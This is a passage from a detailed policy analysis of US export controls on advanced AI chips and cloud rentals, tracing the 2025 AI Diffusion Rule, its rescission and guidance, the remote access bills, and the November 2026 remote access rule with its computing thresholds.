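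For each country in the middle group, BIS set a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve license applications until the country reached the cap and refuse them afterwards. The cap could double if the country's government gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the cap. Because BIS set the cap in TPP, a country that bought faster chips would have reached it with fewer of them.

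BIS intended the caps to let these countries develop any model short of the most advanced. The caps were fairly generous by the standards of early 2025. At the 34 percent utilization that Heim and colleagues assumed, 50,000 H100s in a single cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 69 days. But the cap covered a whole country for three years, and BIS expected leading developers to use far larger clusters by the end of the decade.

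A company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a license, provided neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the limit applied to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a company could not exceed it by ordering through several subsidiaries. Orders within the limit apparently did not count toward the country cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips.

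A cluster of 1,700 H100s would take about five and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, so the exception fit BIS's aim of exempting buyers who could not train the largest models. But the limit reset every January, so a company that bought the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have had about 5,100 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 operations in just under two years.

### Universal and national approval

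Large cloud companies would have needed far more chips than this. BIS already had a program for vetting companies in advance as validated end-users (VEUs), so that suppliers could ship to them without a license for each order. It had opened the program to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split data center approval into two kinds, universal and national.

Universal approval was open to companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A single approval let a company build data centers anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. In return, the company had to keep at least 75 percent of its total computing power in the first group of countries, and could place no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its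 total in the United States.

Suppose an American cloud company owns chips equivalent to 1 million H100s, or about 15.8 billion TPP. If it wanted as much capacity abroad as the rule allowed, it could divide them like this:

| Location | H100 equivalents | TPP | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 7.9 billion | At least 50 percent |
| Partner countries | 250,000 | 3.95 billion | None of their own |
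| Malaysia | 70,000 | 1.1 billion | 7 percent |
| India | 70,000 | 1.1 billion | 7 percent |
| United Arab Emirates | 70,000 | 1.1 billion | 7 percent |
| Brazil | 40,000 | 0.6 billion | Remainder of the 25 percent |

The company could have put more chips in Malaysia than the cap allowed for all licensed buyers there combined. To add another 1,000 there, it would have had to expand its worldwide total by about 14,300, including those 1,000. The ratios therefore favored the largest companies. An American cloud provider with 100,000 H100s could have placed only 7,000 in Malaysia. The ratios counted only chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, not capacity rented from another owner.

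National approval covered one country at a time. It was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, and was the main route to large clusters for companies in the middle group. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the Emirati company G42 as an example of a likely applicant. An approved company had its own limit in each country, separate from the country's cap:

| Period | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents |
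|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
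| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These figures are running totals, not new purchases each quarter. BIS set them to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it thought developers would need for the most advanced models.

National approval might also have depended on diplomacy. One part of the rule required an arrangement between the two governments, while another said only that the United States might seek assurances first. A company in a country with poor relations with the United States could not have told from the text whether it had any chance of approval.

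### The control on model weights

BIS also imposed the first export control on AI models themselves, which covered model weights under their own export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091. Exporting a covered model's weights to any destination required a license. BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and the 18 partners.

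The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose weights the developer had not published. The rule estimated the number of operations with a standard formula:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training examples

For each training example, the computer does about two operations per weight to produce an output and four more per weight to work out how to adjust the weights. In a language model, an example is a token, roughly a short word or part of one. A model with 1 trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore use about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just enough for the rule to cover it.

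Further training counted toward the total, and the training of another model sometimes did too. If more than 10 percent of the operations involved unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^25 operations training a model, a fifth of them on unpublished text from a model with unpublished weights that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The total is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the new model is covered. The company renting out the chips would have seen only the 3 × 10^25. If the text came from another company's chatbot, even the developer might not have known the full figure.

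BIS exempted models with published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted models built on published ones with limited further training. The threshold could rise, because the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. Each better open model could therefore have released some closed ones from control.

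The control also applied to models trained abroad. If a data center in France or Malaysia used controlled chips to train a covered model, the weights came under US export law as a foreign direct product. An exception let companies from the first group of countries store weights anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, if the facility met the rule's main security standards.

### When cloud training became a likely export

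BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was a service, not an export. The Diffusion Rule did not withdraw that position, but once model weights were a controlled item, a training run in the cloud produced something the customer might export.

The rule therefore added a red flag to BIS's compliance guidance, which lists circumstances that should make a company ask more questions. The new flag applied when a provider helped train a covered model for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the first group of countries. BIS saw a "substantial risk" that the model's weights would then be exported to a country for which a license was required. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to apply. If the provider did neither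 and the customer exported the weights illegally, BIS might treat the provider as having aided the violation.

The red flag made it harder for a provider that asked no questions to deny knowledge. It was not a ban, and it didn't settle whether the provider or the customer was the exporter. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security discussed only providers in the United States serving American subsidiaries of foreign companies. The red flag's wording was broader, covering any provider and any customer with a parent outside the first group.

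Suppose a developer in Singapore wants to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its options would have depended on who owned the chips:

- An American provider without approved status could rent it chips in Virginia but had to ask about exports. BIS would probably refuse a license to send the weights to Singapore. The developer could still have kept them in Virginia and sold access to the model from there.
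- An American provider with universal approval could not accept the job without BIS's permission. The condition applied to the whole company and, as worded, covered its data centers in the United States as well as those abroad.
- A French provider that had imported its chips under the exception for partner countries had promised not to rent them out for such training.
- If the developer had its own data center in Singapore under national approval, it could not train the model there either.

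Linklaters' *From Chips to AI Models* described the rule as limiting both the supply of chips and the infrastructure as a service built on them. The limit on services, though, applied only to training at the 4E091 threshold, which few customers could afford. Even an approved operator could rent chips to a Chinese company that was training a smaller model or running a finished one, unless another ban applied.

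### What an approved operator had to do

The owner of the chips applied for approval. If another company operated them, that company needed its own approval, and other companies involved in running the site might have to give BIS written assurances. Most conditions were the same for universal and national approval, and several applied to the operator's entire corporate group.

The rule required data centers to meet security standards equivalent to FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest level for cloud services holding unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. It forbade windows in the server area and required either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to plan for the possible seizure of their chips, detect tampering, and report chips lost or stolen in transit within 30 days.

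Operators had to store covered model weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection. If the permitted speed would let someone copy out the full weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow interface designed for a purpose such as running the model.

Other conditions concerned people and suppliers. An operator could not have ties to the military or military intelligence of a D:5 country or Macau. It had to report investors from those places, apart from very small holdings in some listed companies, and stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from those places. No one who had worked for their governments, intelligence services or armed forces could enter the data center unescorted, and people who had worked for their companies needed extra vetting. These checks applied to staff and others who entered the building, not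 to customers who logged in remotely.

Each January and July, operators had to report the chips they had received and when. Each February and August, they had to give a fuller account of their chips by facility, including any they had lost, moved or resold. They had to keep records for five years and let BIS inspect both records and sites. A company with universal approval also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. An applicant for national approval had to explain how it could show that its chips were still in the approved country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

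Only companies with national approval had to tell BIS who their customers were. They had to list current and potential customers when they applied, unless the law prevented it, and update the list of current customers every six months. A Malaysian company with national approval therefore had to submit a list that an American hyperscaler competing with it under universal approval did not.

Both kinds of operator had to control what customers did through remote access. Besides the ban on training covered models for outsiders, they could not train such models anywhere outside the first group of countries, even for themselves. They could fine-tune an existing covered model if this took no more than 25 percent of its original training operations. They also had to keep logs of use and make sure that nobody used the chips for:

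- weapons work and other activities already forbidden by the end-use rules
- military or intelligence bodies in Macau or a D:5 country, or others that BIS had named
- human rights abuses or repression, including censorship and unlawful surveillance

The rule required "end user due diligence" but did not say which identity documents to collect, how to verify them or how to establish who owned a customer. It had no equivalent of the Customer Identification Program. An operator might have been allowed to accept just a company name and an email address from a small customer, even while having to build a server room without windows.

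BIS could punish an operator by revoking its approval or refusing future licenses. Either penalty would probably have mattered more than the fines in the 2024 proposal to a company that planned to buy tens of thousands of chips a year. The threat was weaker against a company that already had all the chips it needed.

### Resellers and tenants in an approved data center

Suppose the hall in Malaysia held 10,000 H200s (about 158 million TPP) instead of 1,000. That exceeds the small-order exception's yearly limit, so the owner gets national approval. The rest of the chain still consists of the wholesaler in Singapore, the firm with a website and the barely identified customer renting 64 chips.

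Under the rule, a wholesaler that ran the machines was probably their operator and needed its own approval. If the owner ran them and the wholesaler only bought capacity, the wholesaler was a customer. The rule did not define "operator", so a wholesaler that managed the software while the owner maintained the hardware could have been either.

If the wholesaler was a customer, the owner had to put it on the list for BIS. The rule did not clearly require the list to include the firm with the website or the person using the 64 chips. Neither the wholesaler nor the firm had to run the identity checks that the 2024 proposal would have required of resellers.

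The owner was nevertheless responsible for how everyone used its chips. The condition on military, intelligence and repressive uses covered customers' customers too, whether or not the owner knew what they were doing. If the person at the end of the chain worked for a Chinese military laboratory, the owner could have lost its approval without having heard of them. The rule let the owner choose how to guard against this, and a careful owner would have made the wholesaler pass on the conditions, demanded the names of users further down the chain, or refused to allow resale.

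Resale also made the training ban harder to comply with. A reseller might combine capacity from several approved data centers for one customer's training run. Because the ban covered training "in whole or in part", each operator could have been in breach without seeing enough computing to suspect it.

In a colocation arrangement, a tenant that owned its chips had to get its own license, exception or approval, and could not rely on the landlord's. The landlord might have had to give assurances about matters such as physical security.

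### Operators that needed no approval

The original hall of 1,000 H200s is well within the small-order exception. Its owner would have signed a certificate about the quantity of chips and promised not to supply them for uses or to users that export rules already prohibited. It would not have had to meet the security conditions, report its customers or promise anything about cloud training. The whole chain down to the unidentified customer could have continued as before. Only the red flag would have remained to consider if someone wanted to train a covered model, which 1,000 chips could hardly do.

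An owner in a partner country had somewhat more to do, because it had to certify that it would not let companies located or based outside the first group train covered models on its cloud. It did not have to run any particular check on customers, and the supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only once the owner's chips reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The preamble said the promise covered access "sufficient to train" such a model, which would have depended on how much capacity a customer rented. The certificate itself covered access "for training" one, which depends on the customer's purpose, and that is harder for a provider to observe than rented capacity.

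Data centers in the United States needed no export license for chips bought there. A provider that operated only in the United States and had not sought approval was subject to little beyond the red flag, even if it rented tens of thousands of chips to a foreign company, because BIS had chosen to control where chips went and these had not left the country.

Other operators fell outside the conditions because of the chips they used. The license requirement applied only to new shipments, so chips that a data center had lawfully imported earlier carried no conditions. It also did not cover chips below the performance threshold, such as Nvidia's H20. A further exception covered chips not designed or marketed for data centers, unless they were going to Macau, a D:5 country or a company based in one. That exception would have covered many of the gaming chips that individuals rent out through GPU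 marketplaces.

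## The rescission of May 2025 and the guidance that filled the gap

Industry and US partners and allies protested the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia argued in January 2025 that the rule would weaken American companies without improving security, because it covered hardware already widely available. Microsoft accepted the security standards for data centers but wanted the government to drop the quantity limits. It warned that customers in the middle group of countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American chips. The European Commission objected that the rule restricted only some EU members.

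The Trump administration gave similar reasons for abandoning the rule. BIS cited burdensome requirements, stifled innovation and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status" (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). According to the law firm O'Melveny, the diplomatic trouble was in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

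The complaint about allies is the strongest of these. A German company could have imported any number of chips while a Polish one faced a national cap, although both countries belong to the EU and NATO. The harm to innovation is harder to judge because companies never had to comply. Any company outside Macau and the D:5 countries could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, so most buyers would have faced paperwork rather than a limit. The warning about Chinese suppliers depends on how many chips they could export. BIS evidently took that risk seriously, since it issued guidance against using Huawei's AI chips on the day it dropped the rule.

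The rule also had defenders. The AI developer Anthropic supported it in April 2025 but asked BIS to lower the number of chips that companies could buy without a license, because it thought smugglers would exploit the exemption. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, conceded that the rule was "not perfect" but credited it with steps to stop adversaries from using American chips remotely. He criticized President Trump for repealing it without a replacement.

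Amo's defense slightly overstates what the rule would have done. The rule's limits on cloud customers mostly concerned very large training runs and military or repressive uses, so an ordinary Chinese company could still have rented chips to train a smaller model. But the rule would have given BIS customer lists from operators with national approval, which the later guidance did not do.

### An announcement two days before the deadline

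On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that BIS gave no timeline for either. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) suggested that agreements with individual governments might replace the three groups of countries, and cited a new AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates as a possible sign.

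Because a press release cannot amend a regulation, the caps, the approval schemes and the control on model weights stayed in the text of the EAR for another 18 months, although BIS declined to apply them. A company that ignored them was relying on an instruction to officials that BIS could have withdrawn.

Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised that the rules that preceded the Diffusion Rule remained in effect. Gibson Dunn concluded that the data center approval program of October 2024 also remained in effect, without the later division into universal and national approval. But the Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the older rules, so it was not always clear which provisions applied once officials stopped enforcing it.

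The worst confusion was over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself was elsewhere. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the Diffusion Rule had moved the license requirement for some chips to another section of the regulations, and some compliance staff wondered whether the requirement was now suspended along with the rule. On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo circulated in Washington, alleging that nothing now stopped Chinese companies from getting the most advanced chips. BIS replied two days later that the requirement had applied continuously since 2023.

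*What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers regarded that notice as a clarification, not a new restriction. Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disagreed among themselves about whether their policy had opened a gap, so a distributor in Singapore was probably uncertain too. The notice dealt only with supplying chips, so a Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary that needed a license to buy H200s could still rent them from a Malaysian owner.

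BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, but kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips and one license exception for manufacturing.

### When serving a Chinese customer could need a license

BIS published three guidance documents with its May 2025 announcement. In one, BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of US export rules, so merely using them could be a violation. A cloud provider therefore could not safely avoid US controls by switching to Huawei chips. The other two documents covered American chips and the people who rent them.

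BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) updated the advisory opinions that had treated renting as a service outside the EAR. It did not reverse them. Instead it applied the existing catch-all controls, which can require a license for an otherwise unrestricted item because of what someone will do with it. The statement describes three situations:

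- A supplier ships chips to a company such as a foreign IaaS provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- Chips that a provider already holds undergo a change of end use or end user, and someone involved knows that the new use will be such training.
- A US person provides support, or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that it will or may assist such training.

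Training a model for a Chinese customer requires a license only if there is also knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence use or user. Gibson Dunn reads the statement as requiring both kinds of knowledge, and the text supports that reading.

Suppose a company headquartered in Shenzhen wants to use 500 of the chips in the Malaysian hall to train a model that recommends clothes. Under this policy, the owner can accept the job without a license, even if it knows who the customer is. If the owner learns that the model is for a Chinese military intelligence agency, it may need a license to put its existing chips to that use, and an American engineer on its staff may need one to keep working on the job. A supplier that also knows this needs a license to send the owner more chips for the job.

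That last possibility comes closest to regulating the rental itself. A change of use can count as an in-country transfer, as can a delivery, so BIS could argue that a provider makes a transfer when it assigns a rack to a new customer. But the statement refers to chips used "by the transferee", which suggests that somebody has received them. A provider that keeps its machines and sells time on them could therefore argue that it has not transferred anything.

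BIS had a practical reason to name foreign providers. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes Chinese efforts to obtain computing power by smuggling chips through third countries and by gaining access to data centers that already have them. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, considered the policy statement especially relevant to operators of foreign data centers that Chinese clients might use. A Malaysian provider, for example, is not a US person, so the rule on support by US persons does not bind it. BIS can still regulate it through controls on the chips it uses or on the supplier it depends on for more chips.

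The policy's three situations mention only training, not inference, which is the running of a model after training. The press release advertised guidance on both "training and inference" of Chinese AI models. The situations also refer to parties headquartered in China without mentioning the ultimate parent. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary might therefore seem to fall outside them, although training it commissions for its parent would be "on behalf of" a Chinese party.

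### Self-blinding and the Entity List

The policy statement warns that exporters, reexporters and transferors may not "self-blind" to avoid license requirements. For example, a chip supplier may not tell its sales staff to stop asking whom a data center serves because the answer might show that a sale needs a license. The warning does not expand the EAR's definition of knowledge or require anyone to investigate every customer. A supplier that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies would have a reasonable defense.

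In its statement, BIS also warned that it may add a foreign party to the Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, even if the party has broken no rule. Sellers generally need a license to supply organizations on the list. BIS gives the example of training models for Chinese parties when the models "could support" military-intelligence or weapons uses, which is a much lower standard than knowing that a model will have such a use.

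This was probably the most serious threat in the guidance for a foreign cloud provider. BIS would not have to prove what the provider knew, and a listed provider would struggle to buy more American chips. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this to a secondary sanction, a penalty on a foreigner for dealings that US law does not directly govern.

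### Red flags for data centers

The industry guidance lists 11 red flags that should make a chip supplier ask more questions. Many describe an unconvincing buyer, such as one with almost no online presence, or one that gives only a home address for an order too large for personal use. Others are much broader, including one that applies to any customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began. That flag covers every cloud company founded since then.

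Two of the flags deal with data centers. The first applies when a data center does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered. A buyer without them may intend to send the chips elsewhere. The second applies when an IaaS provider, wherever it is located, does not or cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

The flag about users is hard to clear in a hosting chain. The Malaysian owner cannot honestly affirm anything about the person renting 64 chips unless every reseller in between identifies its customers, and BIS did not set out a procedure for that. In its guidance, BIS asks for an affirmation but does not specify what evidence should support it, so a provider could give one after checking only the country each customer typed into a form.

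BIS also recommended that suppliers check when new customers and IaaS providers were incorporated and who owns them, get a written statement that the site can run the servers, and preferably visit or send an independent auditor. It advised extra scrutiny of data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, 10 megawatts would power about 7,000 H200s, while the original hall of 1,000 chips would use about 1.4 megawatts.

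A further list of "best practices" suggests that an IaaS provider attest that it gives no one access to advanced chips to train models for parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The attestation covers more countries than the red flag, which is limited to China, but it concerns only training, while the red flag applies to any use. A provider that rents to a Beijing company running a finished chatbot could therefore truthfully sign the attestation and still trigger the red flag.

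The best practices also suggest that buyers pass the EAR's requirements on to their customers and to other parties in later reexports or transfers. This works well for a distributor reselling chips but poorly for cloud resellers, which normally rent out access without transferring a chip. The guidance also does not tell cloud resellers to run identity checks like those in the 2024 proposal.

### What the guidance could compel

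Law firms agreed that these documents were not regulations, but the firms described the documents' force differently. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argued that they "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters, which could trigger license requirements. Gibson Dunn called the heightened expectations "regulatory in effect".

The guidance could make it harder for a supplier to claim ignorance, but it could not create a license requirement that was missing from the EAR or force a supplier to collect an attestation. Suppose a supplier sells 5,000 chips to a provider that refuses to discuss its users. Ignoring that red flag does not by itself make the sale a violation. But if the provider then trains a model for a Chinese weapons laboratory, BIS can cite the ignored flag as evidence that the supplier avoided learning the truth.

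WilmerHale's phrase goes too far if taken literally, because a supplier can't learn what a particular model is for from a general warning about Chinese customers. BIS would still have to show that the supplier was aware of a high probability of a weapons or military-intelligence use. The location of a customer's headquarters is weak evidence of that, since most Chinese companies that rent computing power are presumably ordinary businesses.

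Suppliers nevertheless had good reason to follow the guidance. WilmerHale reports that a senior BIS official had recently promised larger penalties when red flags were present or a company had not checked adequately. A large chip maker could easily ask for the attestations, and a cloud provider that wanted its chips would have had trouble refusing.

### Customer screening as a license condition

In January 2026 BIS issued a license policy that made customer screening a condition for one group of buyers, companies in China that want the H200 and similar chips. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the license applicant, usually the seller, must list any of those users with ties to China and certain other places.

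Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai wants 1,000 H200s to rent out. Nearly all its users will be Chinese, so the seller would have to submit a nearly complete customer list. It can get that list only from the buyer, and the list will be out of date as soon as a new customer signs up. BIS would also find it hard to check the facts in Shanghai. Still, a license condition is binding, unlike guidance. Breaching one violates the EAR, and BIS can refuse the next application.

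The policy left screening duties oddly uneven. A Chinese cloud company had to screen its remote users to get H200s. A Malaysian company with no parent in a D:5 country or Macau generally needed no license for the same chips until November 2026, so it had only the guidance to consider. An American provider renting out chips in Virginia had no duty to identify its foreign customers.

### Bills on remote access

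Members of Congress wanted to give BIS clear authority over cloud rentals. In April 2025, Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act. The bill covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

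The bill would remove the main obstacle that BIS has faced since 2009 by allowing it to require a license for a Chinese company to use chips in Virginia, even though no chip leaves the country and the provider exports nothing. BIS would still have to write any rules that ban rentals or make providers check identities. It would have to inform two congressional committees in advance but would not need their approval.

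The text of the bill that the House debated has no list of countries or uses, so a future Secretary could apply it to a customer in France. Representative Michael Baumgartner, who supported the bill, described it as narrower than that. He told the House that it concerned foreign persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and gave examples such as spyware and offensive hacking.

The bill also defines remote access to include access on a "negligent" basis. That would go beyond the EAR's knowledge standard and might let BIS bring civil cases against providers that should have known whom they were serving. The drafting is awkward because it attaches the negligence to the foreign user's access rather than the provider's conduct. A separate sentence keeps the higher standard of proof for crimes.

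The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* and WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action on either bill as of June 2026.

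A more modest proposal followed that month. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, though a provider that chose not to identify its customers would have nothing to report. Critics of the 2024 proposal had objected that the Stored Communications Act limits what providers may tell the government about customers, a problem the bill would presumably ease.

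In August 2026 Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four more bills on export controls and Chinese espionage. One would require an annual assessment of China's AI capabilities, including its computing capacity and its attempts to evade US controls, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The assessment could show how much Chinese developers depend on rented chips, but it would place no duty on the companies that rent them out.

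Commerce issued its own rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, without waiting for Congress to give it new authority. Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

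## The remote access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a US license to supply AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows the data center will rent a large amount of computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. The US has tried to regulate cloud rentals in general since 2021, and this is the first attempt to take effect. The requirement comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also requires licenses for chip shipments to five more countries and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule. The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, following an executive order that adopted the term.

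BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which binds companies at once, and set a comment deadline of 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip prior notice and comment. Operators therefore have to comply while they contest the rule, whereas critics of the 2024 proposal could object before it bound anyone.

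### Megaspeed and the authorship of the rule

Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy advanced chips had been renting them in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, drew the most attention. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. Sending the chips to China without a license would have broken export rules that date from 2022, while renting them out from Singapore was mostly legal until November 2026.

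*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out. He was back in the post by 4 December, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the Megaspeed scandal. The timing fits, but the scandal probably sped up the rule more than it shaped its content. BIS had been considering what to do about Chinese use of IaaS since October 2023, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as long awaited before its release. The rule also does not name Megaspeed as its cause.

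The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the National Security Council and the Treasury had written the November 2026 remote access rule and directed the work on it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This could matter to operators because they will presumably take their questions to BIS, which attributes the text to others.

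### What section 744.24 requires

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, covers exports and reexports of advanced chips, and transfers of them within a foreign country. Such a transaction requires a license when the person making it has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data center that will give certain customers access, whether directly or through others, to a "significant volume" of computing power. The control applies if the data center provides this access "to or for" an entity that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is.

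The license requirement applies to the chips, although one press account, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. BIS has left standing its 2009 and 2014 opinions that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR. The restrictions depend on where the customers have their headquarters, so they can apply to a data center in Malaysia or France. Johnson, in another press account, describes them as falling on data centers in embargoed countries.

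The word "for" extends the control to work done on a client's behalf. If a Singapore firm rents 900 chips to train a model for a company in Beijing, the computing is for the Beijing company even if that company never logs in.

For the Malaysian hall of 1,000 H200s, the duty could first arise when the owner buys the chips. A supplier that knows the owner plans to rent 900 of them to a Beijing company needs a license to ship them. If the owner buys the chips for Malaysian customers and takes on the Beijing company a year later, the duty falls on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the person holding the chips took no part in the original purchase.

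The provision on later changes of use goes further than the rest of the section. BIS now requires a license when a provider starts supplying a large amount of computing to Chinese companies, even though the machines stay where they are. Until now, even with the guidance of May 2025, a provider that kept its machines and sold time on them could argue that it had transferred nothing.

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, related software and technology, and products with the same capabilities that BIS classifies under other headings, such as encryption. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It has no minimum for American content, so a company that knows of the prohibited end use cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign-made server.

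BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is a licensing requirement and not a ban. How strict it is will depend largely on decisions BIS has yet to make.

### The threshold in chips and racks

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million TPP, added up over the chips. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,824, which gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

These chips usually come eight to a server, so 758 of them fill 95 servers. At four servers to a rack, that is about 24 racks, which draw roughly 1.1 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 system holds 72 chips with a TPP of about 40,000 each, or 2.9 million for the rack. About 300 of these chips, or a little over four racks, pass the threshold. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of TPP, the number of chips a Chinese customer can rent without triggering it will fall as chips get faster.

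The threshold is low compared with earlier measures. At 34 percent utilization, 758 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. The Diffusion Rule would have let most buyers import more than twice that capacity every year without a license.

A developer just under the threshold could still train a model that was among the best openly available at the end of 2024, though probably not a leading model of late 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which match the H100's peak speed but exchange data with each other more slowly. The same training would take about five months on 758 H800s.

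TPP measures processing speed rather than the total amount of computation performed. A customer that runs 700 H200s for three years therefore stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it, unless BIS treats so short a rental as insignificant. Using TPP makes the threshold easy to apply at a single site, because the operator knows how many chips it has assigned to each account without inspecting what the customer does with them.

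The controls on physical exports have no comparable allowance. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a license to buy a single H200 but can rent 700 without one. BIS calls the remote access rule "a logical extension" of the physical controls. The allowance makes sense if the concern is the training of large models, because a few hundred rented chips cannot train one quickly and their owner can still switch them off.

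### How the rule adds up rented chips

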